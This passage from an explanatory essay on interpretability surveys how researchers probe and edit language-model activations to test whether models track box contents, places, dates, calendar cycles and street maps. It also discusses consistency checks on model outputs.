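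The model therefore seems to gather the relevant sentences in parallel when it needs them. It can answer correctly without keeping a running record of what each box contains. Researchers could establish this only because the rule for updating the boxes gives the correct contents of each one after every sentence. An atlas gives each city's position but no intermediate steps, so it can't support a comparable test of how a model arrives at a latitude.

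One reason for caution is that CodeLlama is bad at the task. Given only the bare text to complete, as it was for the probes, CodeLlama named the exact contents of changed, non-empty boxes at most 29% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26% and 56% with the same prompt. For boxes affected by one operation, adding instructions raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 29% to 75%, and two worked examples raised it to 91%. Tang and colleagues also found signs that worked examples change how CodeLlama processes removals. A more reliable model, or CodeLlama with a better prompt, might still keep a list.

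### A tag that removes an object from every box

Tang and colleagues also studied how the models carry out each operation. The models handle PUT much as they handle the opening description. Attention heads are the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the question mentions Box 2, some heads find the earlier mention of Box 2 and pass on where the associated object appears in the text. Heads in later layers then use that position to fetch the object's name.

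REMOVE is harder to explain because it has to keep the model from naming an object. The researchers compared the model's scores for possible answers with and without a sentence such as "Remove the cup from Box 3". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the cup's much less, so the cup fell in the ranking. The cup also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box. This suggested that the model marks the cup as removed without tying the mark to Box 3.

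To find the mark, they trained probes to distinguish objects that were in a box, objects that had been removed from it and objects that had never been there. The probes could read this information both at the object's name and at the box number in the REMOVE sentence. The researchers then erased it from one of these places at a time. If a probe reads a property along a single direction w of length 1, erasing that property from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

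h′ = h − (w · h)w

To erase several directions, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies in the space they span. When the researchers did this at the object's name in an early layer, the model often listed the removed object again. Erasing the information at the box number didn't have this effect, even though the probes were more accurate there. The signal that affects the model's output is therefore a "remove tag" on the object, and the tag doesn't specify a box.

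This crude tag works in the original task because each object exists only once, so removing the only cup from Box 3 has the same result as removing it from every box. MOVE fits this account less well. Tang and colleagues describe it as a remove tag on the object plus a second tag that places it in its new box. If the remove tag alone determined the answer, a moved cup would disappear from its new box too, so the second tag must be able to outweigh it.

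The account predicts errors in texts that the original task doesn't include. The researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three situations. This table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of those errors that erasing the tag repaired:

| Situation | Correct answer | Errors, CodeLlama-13B / Llama-3.1-70B | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What does Box 3 contain? | hat | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
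| A pill is in Box 0, and a jar and a pill are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What does Box 3 contain? | jar, pill | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What does Box 0 contain? | apple, peach | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The two pills are the clearest test, because there is nothing odd about two boxes each containing a pill. CodeLlama still left out the second pill in more than half of the texts. The instruction about the hat, by contrast, is odd because the hat isn't in Box 0, and a person might well assume that the writer meant Box 3.

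Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when the peach came back. A tag that ignores the order of events should have hidden the returned peach, so the larger model must have some way to account for order. CodeLlama did fail, and erasing the tag repaired only about a quarter of its errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that handling a returned object requires putting several operations in order, which removing a tag can't do. Llama's 50% repair rate is based on only a few errors, and all the repair rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that worked best.

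This sequence resembles ordinary science more than most probing does, because a proposed mechanism predicted specific errors in new situations where the rules determined the right answers, and those errors occurred. The rules give the correct state for any text, but researchers choose the texts, and their choice may not separate one mechanism from another. For example, a task in which no object ever appears twice can't distinguish proper removal from a tag that hides an object everywhere.

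### Rearrangements that name no objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that models can learn to combine changes across their layers. They trained some transformers from scratch and fine-tuned others to follow a sequence of rearrangements and output the order of the objects after each one. For example, swapping the first two objects in ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

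Many other tracking problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be translated into this task when it involves five or more objects.

One way to solve it is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. Another relies on the fact that one can group them freely:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

The two swaps in the example combine into the single rearrangement "move the first object to the end", whatever the objects are. A transformer can combine neighboring rearrangements in one layer, combine the results in the next, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements combined, so eight rearrangements take three such layers and 100 take seven.

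Li, Guo and Andreas predicted what probes and interventions should show for each method. The share of correct states that a probe can read should grow steadily from layer to layer if the model applies one rearrangement per layer, and double from layer to layer if it combines groups of rearrangements. Their models matched the second pattern, and they found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time. As a shortcut, some models first checked whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects.

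Neither group found a model that simulates events one by one. But the rearrangement models build up the combined effect of many changes across their layers, while CodeLlama doesn't seem to do this for boxes. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes mainly from the wording of the tasks. "Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 2" names the coin, so a model can find it later by looking back at the text. With "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", a model has to work out what was in each box to determine what moved, because the instruction names no object.

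Differences in training probably matter too. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the correct order after every rearrangement, so the current state always had to be available. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires having the contents of seven boxes ready before they are needed. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding swaps without object names to the box task and repeating the probes on the same pretrained models. If wording is the main reason, signs of combined changes should appear without any special training.

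### Beyond a small artificial world

The exact rules that make all this possible describe a tiny world. A box contains a coin or it doesn't, the text states every event, and three verbs cover all of them. Labeling is harder even in TextWorld, where a simulator records the location of everything, because the text may not yet have revealed what is behind a closed door. A probe should then answer "unknown", but it is not obvious which facts a reader could already infer. Li, Nye and Andreas trained another BART model to predict the facts from the text, and they labeled a fact unknown when that model was unsure. Part of their ground truth therefore came from a neural network of the same kind as the one they were testing.

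Ground truth is even harder to establish for ordinary text. If a recipe includes the step "beat two eggs into the flour", it is debatable whether the bowl still contains eggs afterward, and someone has to write a rule to decide.

Results from tests of tracking objects through numbered boxes may not carry over to stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on more natural narratives and found that some with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities. Earlier work on boxes had suggested that this requires at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. The paper argues that the box task differs fundamentally from how readers automatically update their understanding as they follow a story.

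Stories may also be easier because they offer more cues. If a character puts milk in the fridge, a model can guess where the milk is without tracking it, and numbered boxes remove such cues. The people in the same study were far from perfect at tracking entities, so agreement with human readers would be a poor substitute for a rule. To determine the correct state after every sentence of a natural story, a researcher has to decide what each sentence changes, and the score will depend on those decisions.

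## Tests of whether a model uses the structure that can be read from it

In the experiments on beakers and removed objects, researchers edited a model's activations to test whether the model uses what a probe can read from them. Some effects of such edits are much stronger evidence than others, though researchers tend to call them all causal.

Suppose that a researcher edits the activation for Cairo so that a probe reads its latitude as 40 degrees north instead of 30. If the model uses this latitude whenever a question depends on it, geometry determines what the answers should become:

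| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What is Cairo's latitude? | 30° N | 40° N |
| How far is Cairo from Khartoum? | 1,600 km | 2,700 km |
| Which is farther north, Cairo or Athens? | Athens | Cairo |
| What is Cairo's longitude? | 31° E | 31° E |
| Which river flows through Cairo? | the Nile | the Nile |

The weakest evidence is that the edit changes some answer. Almost any large edit can do this, because activations outside their usual range disrupt the model, so the researcher has to compare the edit with random edits of the same size. A change in the predicted direction, such as a longer distance to Khartoum, is stronger evidence. The most demanding test is whether the distance grows by about 1,100 kilometers while the model's answers about longitude and the river stay the same. Only this resembles testing a law, because a slightly wrong account of the representation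 would fail it.

### Neurons that respond to places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that Llama-2 uses this structure by searching for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. They found some that predict places or dates fairly well by themselves. They argue that a trained probe gives a rough upper limit on what the model represents, while a neuron gives a lower limit, because nobody trained the neuron to predict coordinates. But they chose the neurons for resembling a probe, so the neurons share the probe's ambiguity, since a neuron that simply responds to Europe would also correlate with latitude.

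The researchers then intervened on one neuron in the 7B model whose values correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompts named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token had to supply the decade. They set the neuron to the same value on every token, tried a range of values, and repeated this with nine other neurons from the same layer. For one famous song, one famous film and one famous book, adjusting the time neuron alone could change the predicted decade.

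This shows that the neuron affects an answer about dates. But the researchers had no rule for which neuron value should produce which decade, so they couldn't test whether the answer changed by the right amount. They also didn't check whether the same change to the neuron would affect unrelated answers, such as who sang the song.

In another experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero and looked for the places in Wikipedia articles where the model's next-word prediction worsened most. Without one space neuron, in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the model gave the word "Europe" only about a seventh of its former probability. Without another, it predicted the climate types of tropical towns less accurately. Both effects are consistent with the neurons carrying information about location.

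The results for the time neurons are harder to interpret. For one of them, seven of the ten worst-affected passages concern records from 1991 to 1993, and the missing word is often the start of a title. The neuron might represent the date or respond to the pop and country music of those years. A list of the ten largest effects also doesn't show how much the neuron matters in other passages.

### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

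Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited represented locations directly. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities. They then changed a city's activation h in small steps:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − ∂L/∂hₜ

Here L is the probe's error relative to a chosen location, and its gradient ∂L/∂hₜ is the direction in which that error grows fastest. Subtracting the gradient from hₜ therefore moves the probe's reading toward the chosen location.

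In the first test, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's last layer to predict a city's country. Moving GPT-Neo's activations toward the cities' true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. When the researchers moved Tokyo's activations toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. These changes were in the right direction but too small to change the classifier's answer, which should have become Argentina. Because the classifier is not part of the model, its labels show only that the edit reaches the last layer, not what the model does with it.

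The second test measured how accurately GPT-Neo named the country after prompts ending in "is located in the country of". After 80 steps toward the true coordinates, accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points. After 80 steps in the opposite direction, it fell by about 50 points, to almost zero, so the model must have been right only about half the time to begin with. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates couldn't help much. But if wrong coordinates had caused many of its mistakes, correcting them should have helped more.

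The size of the steps may explain the difference. One of the two error measures they used is squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so steps toward the target shrink as the reading gets closer, while steps away from it keep growing. After 80 steps away, the activation could be so unusual that the model would fail regardless of what the edit meant. A random edit of the same size would test this, but they report random edits only for the classifier.

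In Barenholtz's study, nearly all of a coordinate probe's R² depended on information about countries, so an edit guided by such a probe may mostly change the represented country. Asking the model which country the city is in after the edit therefore can't show whether it uses coordinates. A more informative test would move Kyoto's represented position to that of Sapporo, which is also in Japan, and ask whether Kyoto is north of Tokyo.

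### Changing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, measured how the size of an edit affects the answer. For properties such as birth year, population and latitude, they recorded a model's activations and answers for 1,000 well-known people or places. They used partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the answers. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted its answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91.

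They then added multiples of a single direction to the activations and asked the question again. These are some of the model's answers about the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902:

| Strength of the edit | Birth year given |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.1 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1957 |
| 0.7 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 2012 |

The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the birth year was 0.98, because the year never got earlier as the strength increased. But the size of the change was erratic. Raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.4 added 28 years, while lowering it from −0.1 to −1.0 subtracted only two. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the rank correlation was also 0.98, although the answers jumped from 40,000 to 10 million and ended at 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the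 model jumps to numbers that are common in its training text.

Averaged over 100 people or places, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest of six properties to decode, with an R² of 0.43 compared with at least 0.79 for the others, yet the edits controlled it better than they controlled longitude. Here too, a probe's accuracy predicted an edit's effect poorly, although part of longitude's low score may come from its wraparound at 180 degrees.

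Heinzerling and Inui also measured what the edits did to other properties, which few studies of this kind do. In Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property they meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so an edit to one property affected the others almost as much. They suggest that different properties partly share directions for small and large numbers in general.

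Some side effects may be correct, however. Edits along the birth-year direction also changed the model's output for the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. If Popper had been born in 1957, he would presumably have died later than 1994, but no rule determines how much later. Biographies follow no law that would specify which outputs should change and which should not.

### Moving around the week

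The calendar has such a rule, because two days after Monday is always Wednesday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, like those that Karkada and colleagues derive from word statistics. They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

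| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has the circles, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day d lies at

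(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the plane of the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts. The model should then answer "Two days from Monday is" with Saturday. They measured how far the edit shifted the model's scores from the original answer to the new one. In early layers, the edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

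They also tried points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the angle represents the day.

This result is stronger than those for places and birth years, because the calendar predicts one exact answer for every edit. But the edit erased all other information at the day's name, so the result shows that the circle is sufficient, not that the model relies on it when the other information is present. Engels and colleagues also asked the edited models only about the date, so they couldn't have detected side effects.

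They conclude that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The natural interpretation is that the model adds two days by rotating two steps around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February.

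Both methods give February, so Feucht and colleagues needed a test that could distinguish them. They took the part of the activation that carries the result in layer 18, halfway through the model, and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, nothing in that activation should distinguish 14 from 2. Instead, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months prompts, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Two prompts whose answer is March, but whose sums are 3 and 15, produced different numbers.

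The reverse also worked, as inserting the result of "6+8=" into a prompt about months tended to make the model answer February. Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum with circles whose periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

These findings are consistent with the earlier edits. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month, and Llama-3.1-8B also has a circle there. At the end of the prompt, where the model calculates the answer, Feucht and colleagues could reliably detect the month circle only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The circle therefore seems to hold the input, and perhaps the answer, while the calculation uses ordinary numbers. This also fits the model's mistakes, most of which occur when the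 answer runs past the end of the cycle, as with two months after December.

Feucht and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test against a law, because its predicted result is an exact number and it distinguishes two ways of calculating the same answer. They have only a tentative explanation for the extra 100, which is a side effect, and they studied only addition in one model.

### A street map that can't exist

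Consistency tests use a model's outputs, not its activations, to check whether those outputs could all describe the same world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to taxi routes in Manhattan a year before the orbit study.

The training routes connect pickup and dropoff points from real taxi rides on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One transformer was trained on the shortest routes, a second on routes that are shortest when street lengths are varied a little to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. On new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

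Legal turns are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full.

Telling two states apart can require several moves. Suppose a driver at corner A can go north and then east, while a driver at corner B can go north and then only west. Both can go north, so the next turn doesn't distinguish the corners, but the sequence "north, east" does. Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest sequences legal from one state but not the other the boundary between the two states. They count the model as allowing a sequence if it gives every turn in the sequence a probability above 1%.

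Their first measure, compression, tests whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. It compares two routes that have reached the same corner and are headed for the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both routes, and 0 if it allows any continuation after only one of them.

The second measure, distinction, tests whether the model tells different histories apart. It takes two routes that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary with the true one:

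recall = (true separating sequences that the model also separates) / (all true separating sequences)

precision = (the model's separating sequences that truly separate the states) / (all the model's separating sequences)

These are the results, next to those of two standard tests:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall |
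|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

A linear probe can locate the taxi in more than 90% of cases even when the model's outputs don't fit a single map. The model trained on random walks tells corners apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes to the same place differently.

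The low distinction scores may partly reflect what the models learned to do. A model trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%, even if its activations contain the street. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the taxi reached its current location.

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by each model's routes. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk model still contained streets that run east but are labeled "northwest", and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. They then drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's mistakes. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain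 the model's map.

They also forced detours by randomly replacing some of a model's chosen turns with other legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours, so a model with an impossible map can still handle detours well. Recovering from a detour depends on knowing the new position. This is closer to what distinction measures, and the random-walk model does well on distinction.

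The same study tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined the seating. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are now old, and the three-seat puzzle has so few arrangements that newer models may simply list them all.

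### Answers that have to fit together

Geography allows an even stricter consistency test than the street map, because the distances between cities constrain one another. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance a model gives between cities i and j, and let R be the Earth's radius of about 6,371 kilometers. If the cities lie on a sphere, the table with the entries

cos(dᵢⱼ / R)

can have at most three nonzero eigenvalues, none of them negative, because each position in space has three coordinates. Twenty cities have 190 distances between them, but 37 numbers are enough to fix their arrangement on a globe. That leaves 153 checks, none of which requires the true distances.

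Suppose a model's answers place four cities about 10,000 kilometers from one another, a quarter of the way around the Earth. These distances never violate the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, and any three of the cities would fit on a globe, but all four would not. The table then has four equal eigenvalues, so the test detects the contradiction. Real answers contain rounding errors, so a researcher would have to check whether the extra eigenvalues are larger than rounding can explain.

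*GPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' knowledge of coordinates, measures errors in distance as percentages. Such a score can't replace the test for a sphere. A model with an average error of 5% might make every distance 5% too long, in which case the distances fit a slightly larger globe, or make each one 5% too long or too short at random, in which case they may not fit any globe.

Other work looks for a sphere in the model's activations. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares representations of cities with distances on a plane, a cylinder and a sphere. However, a model might represent the globe in some other form and still answer correctly, because the distances in its answers have to fit a sphere but its activations do not. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which trains models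 on a world of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones, argues that there is no fundamental reason for a nonlinear model to use any particular geometry.

The simplest test for dates is to ask the model which of two people was born first, for every pair in a group. If it puts Popper before Turing, Turing before Sagan and Sagan before Popper, no set of birth years fits its answers. Random answers produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, so a model has to produce far fewer. Asking for the number of years between births is stricter, because the interval from Popper to Sagan must equal the sum of the intervals from Popper to Turing and from Turing to Sagan.

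Passing these tests doesn't make the answers true. A model that ordered people alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and one that placed every city on a mirror image of the globe would give consistent distances, so researchers also need to measure accuracy. A model could also pass by recalling coordinates and calculating each distance step by step, which would show that it can do geometry but not that its activations contain a map.

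Color allows fewer checks. If a model ranks colors by lightness, the ranking shouldn't contain cycles. But people's judgments of color differences don't add up the way years do, so a model's don't have to either. A model whose ratings don't fit into a flat space might be imitating people correctly.

Consistency tests could also make interventions more demanding. After moving Cairo's represented latitude to 40 degrees north, a researcher could ask the model for Cairo's distance to twenty other cities and find the single point that best fits the answers. If that point lay at 40 degrees north and Cairo's old longitude, the model would almost certainly be using the edited position. If some distances fit the new position and others the old one, the model would probably be getting at least some of them from elsewhere, such as memorized facts about pairs of cities.
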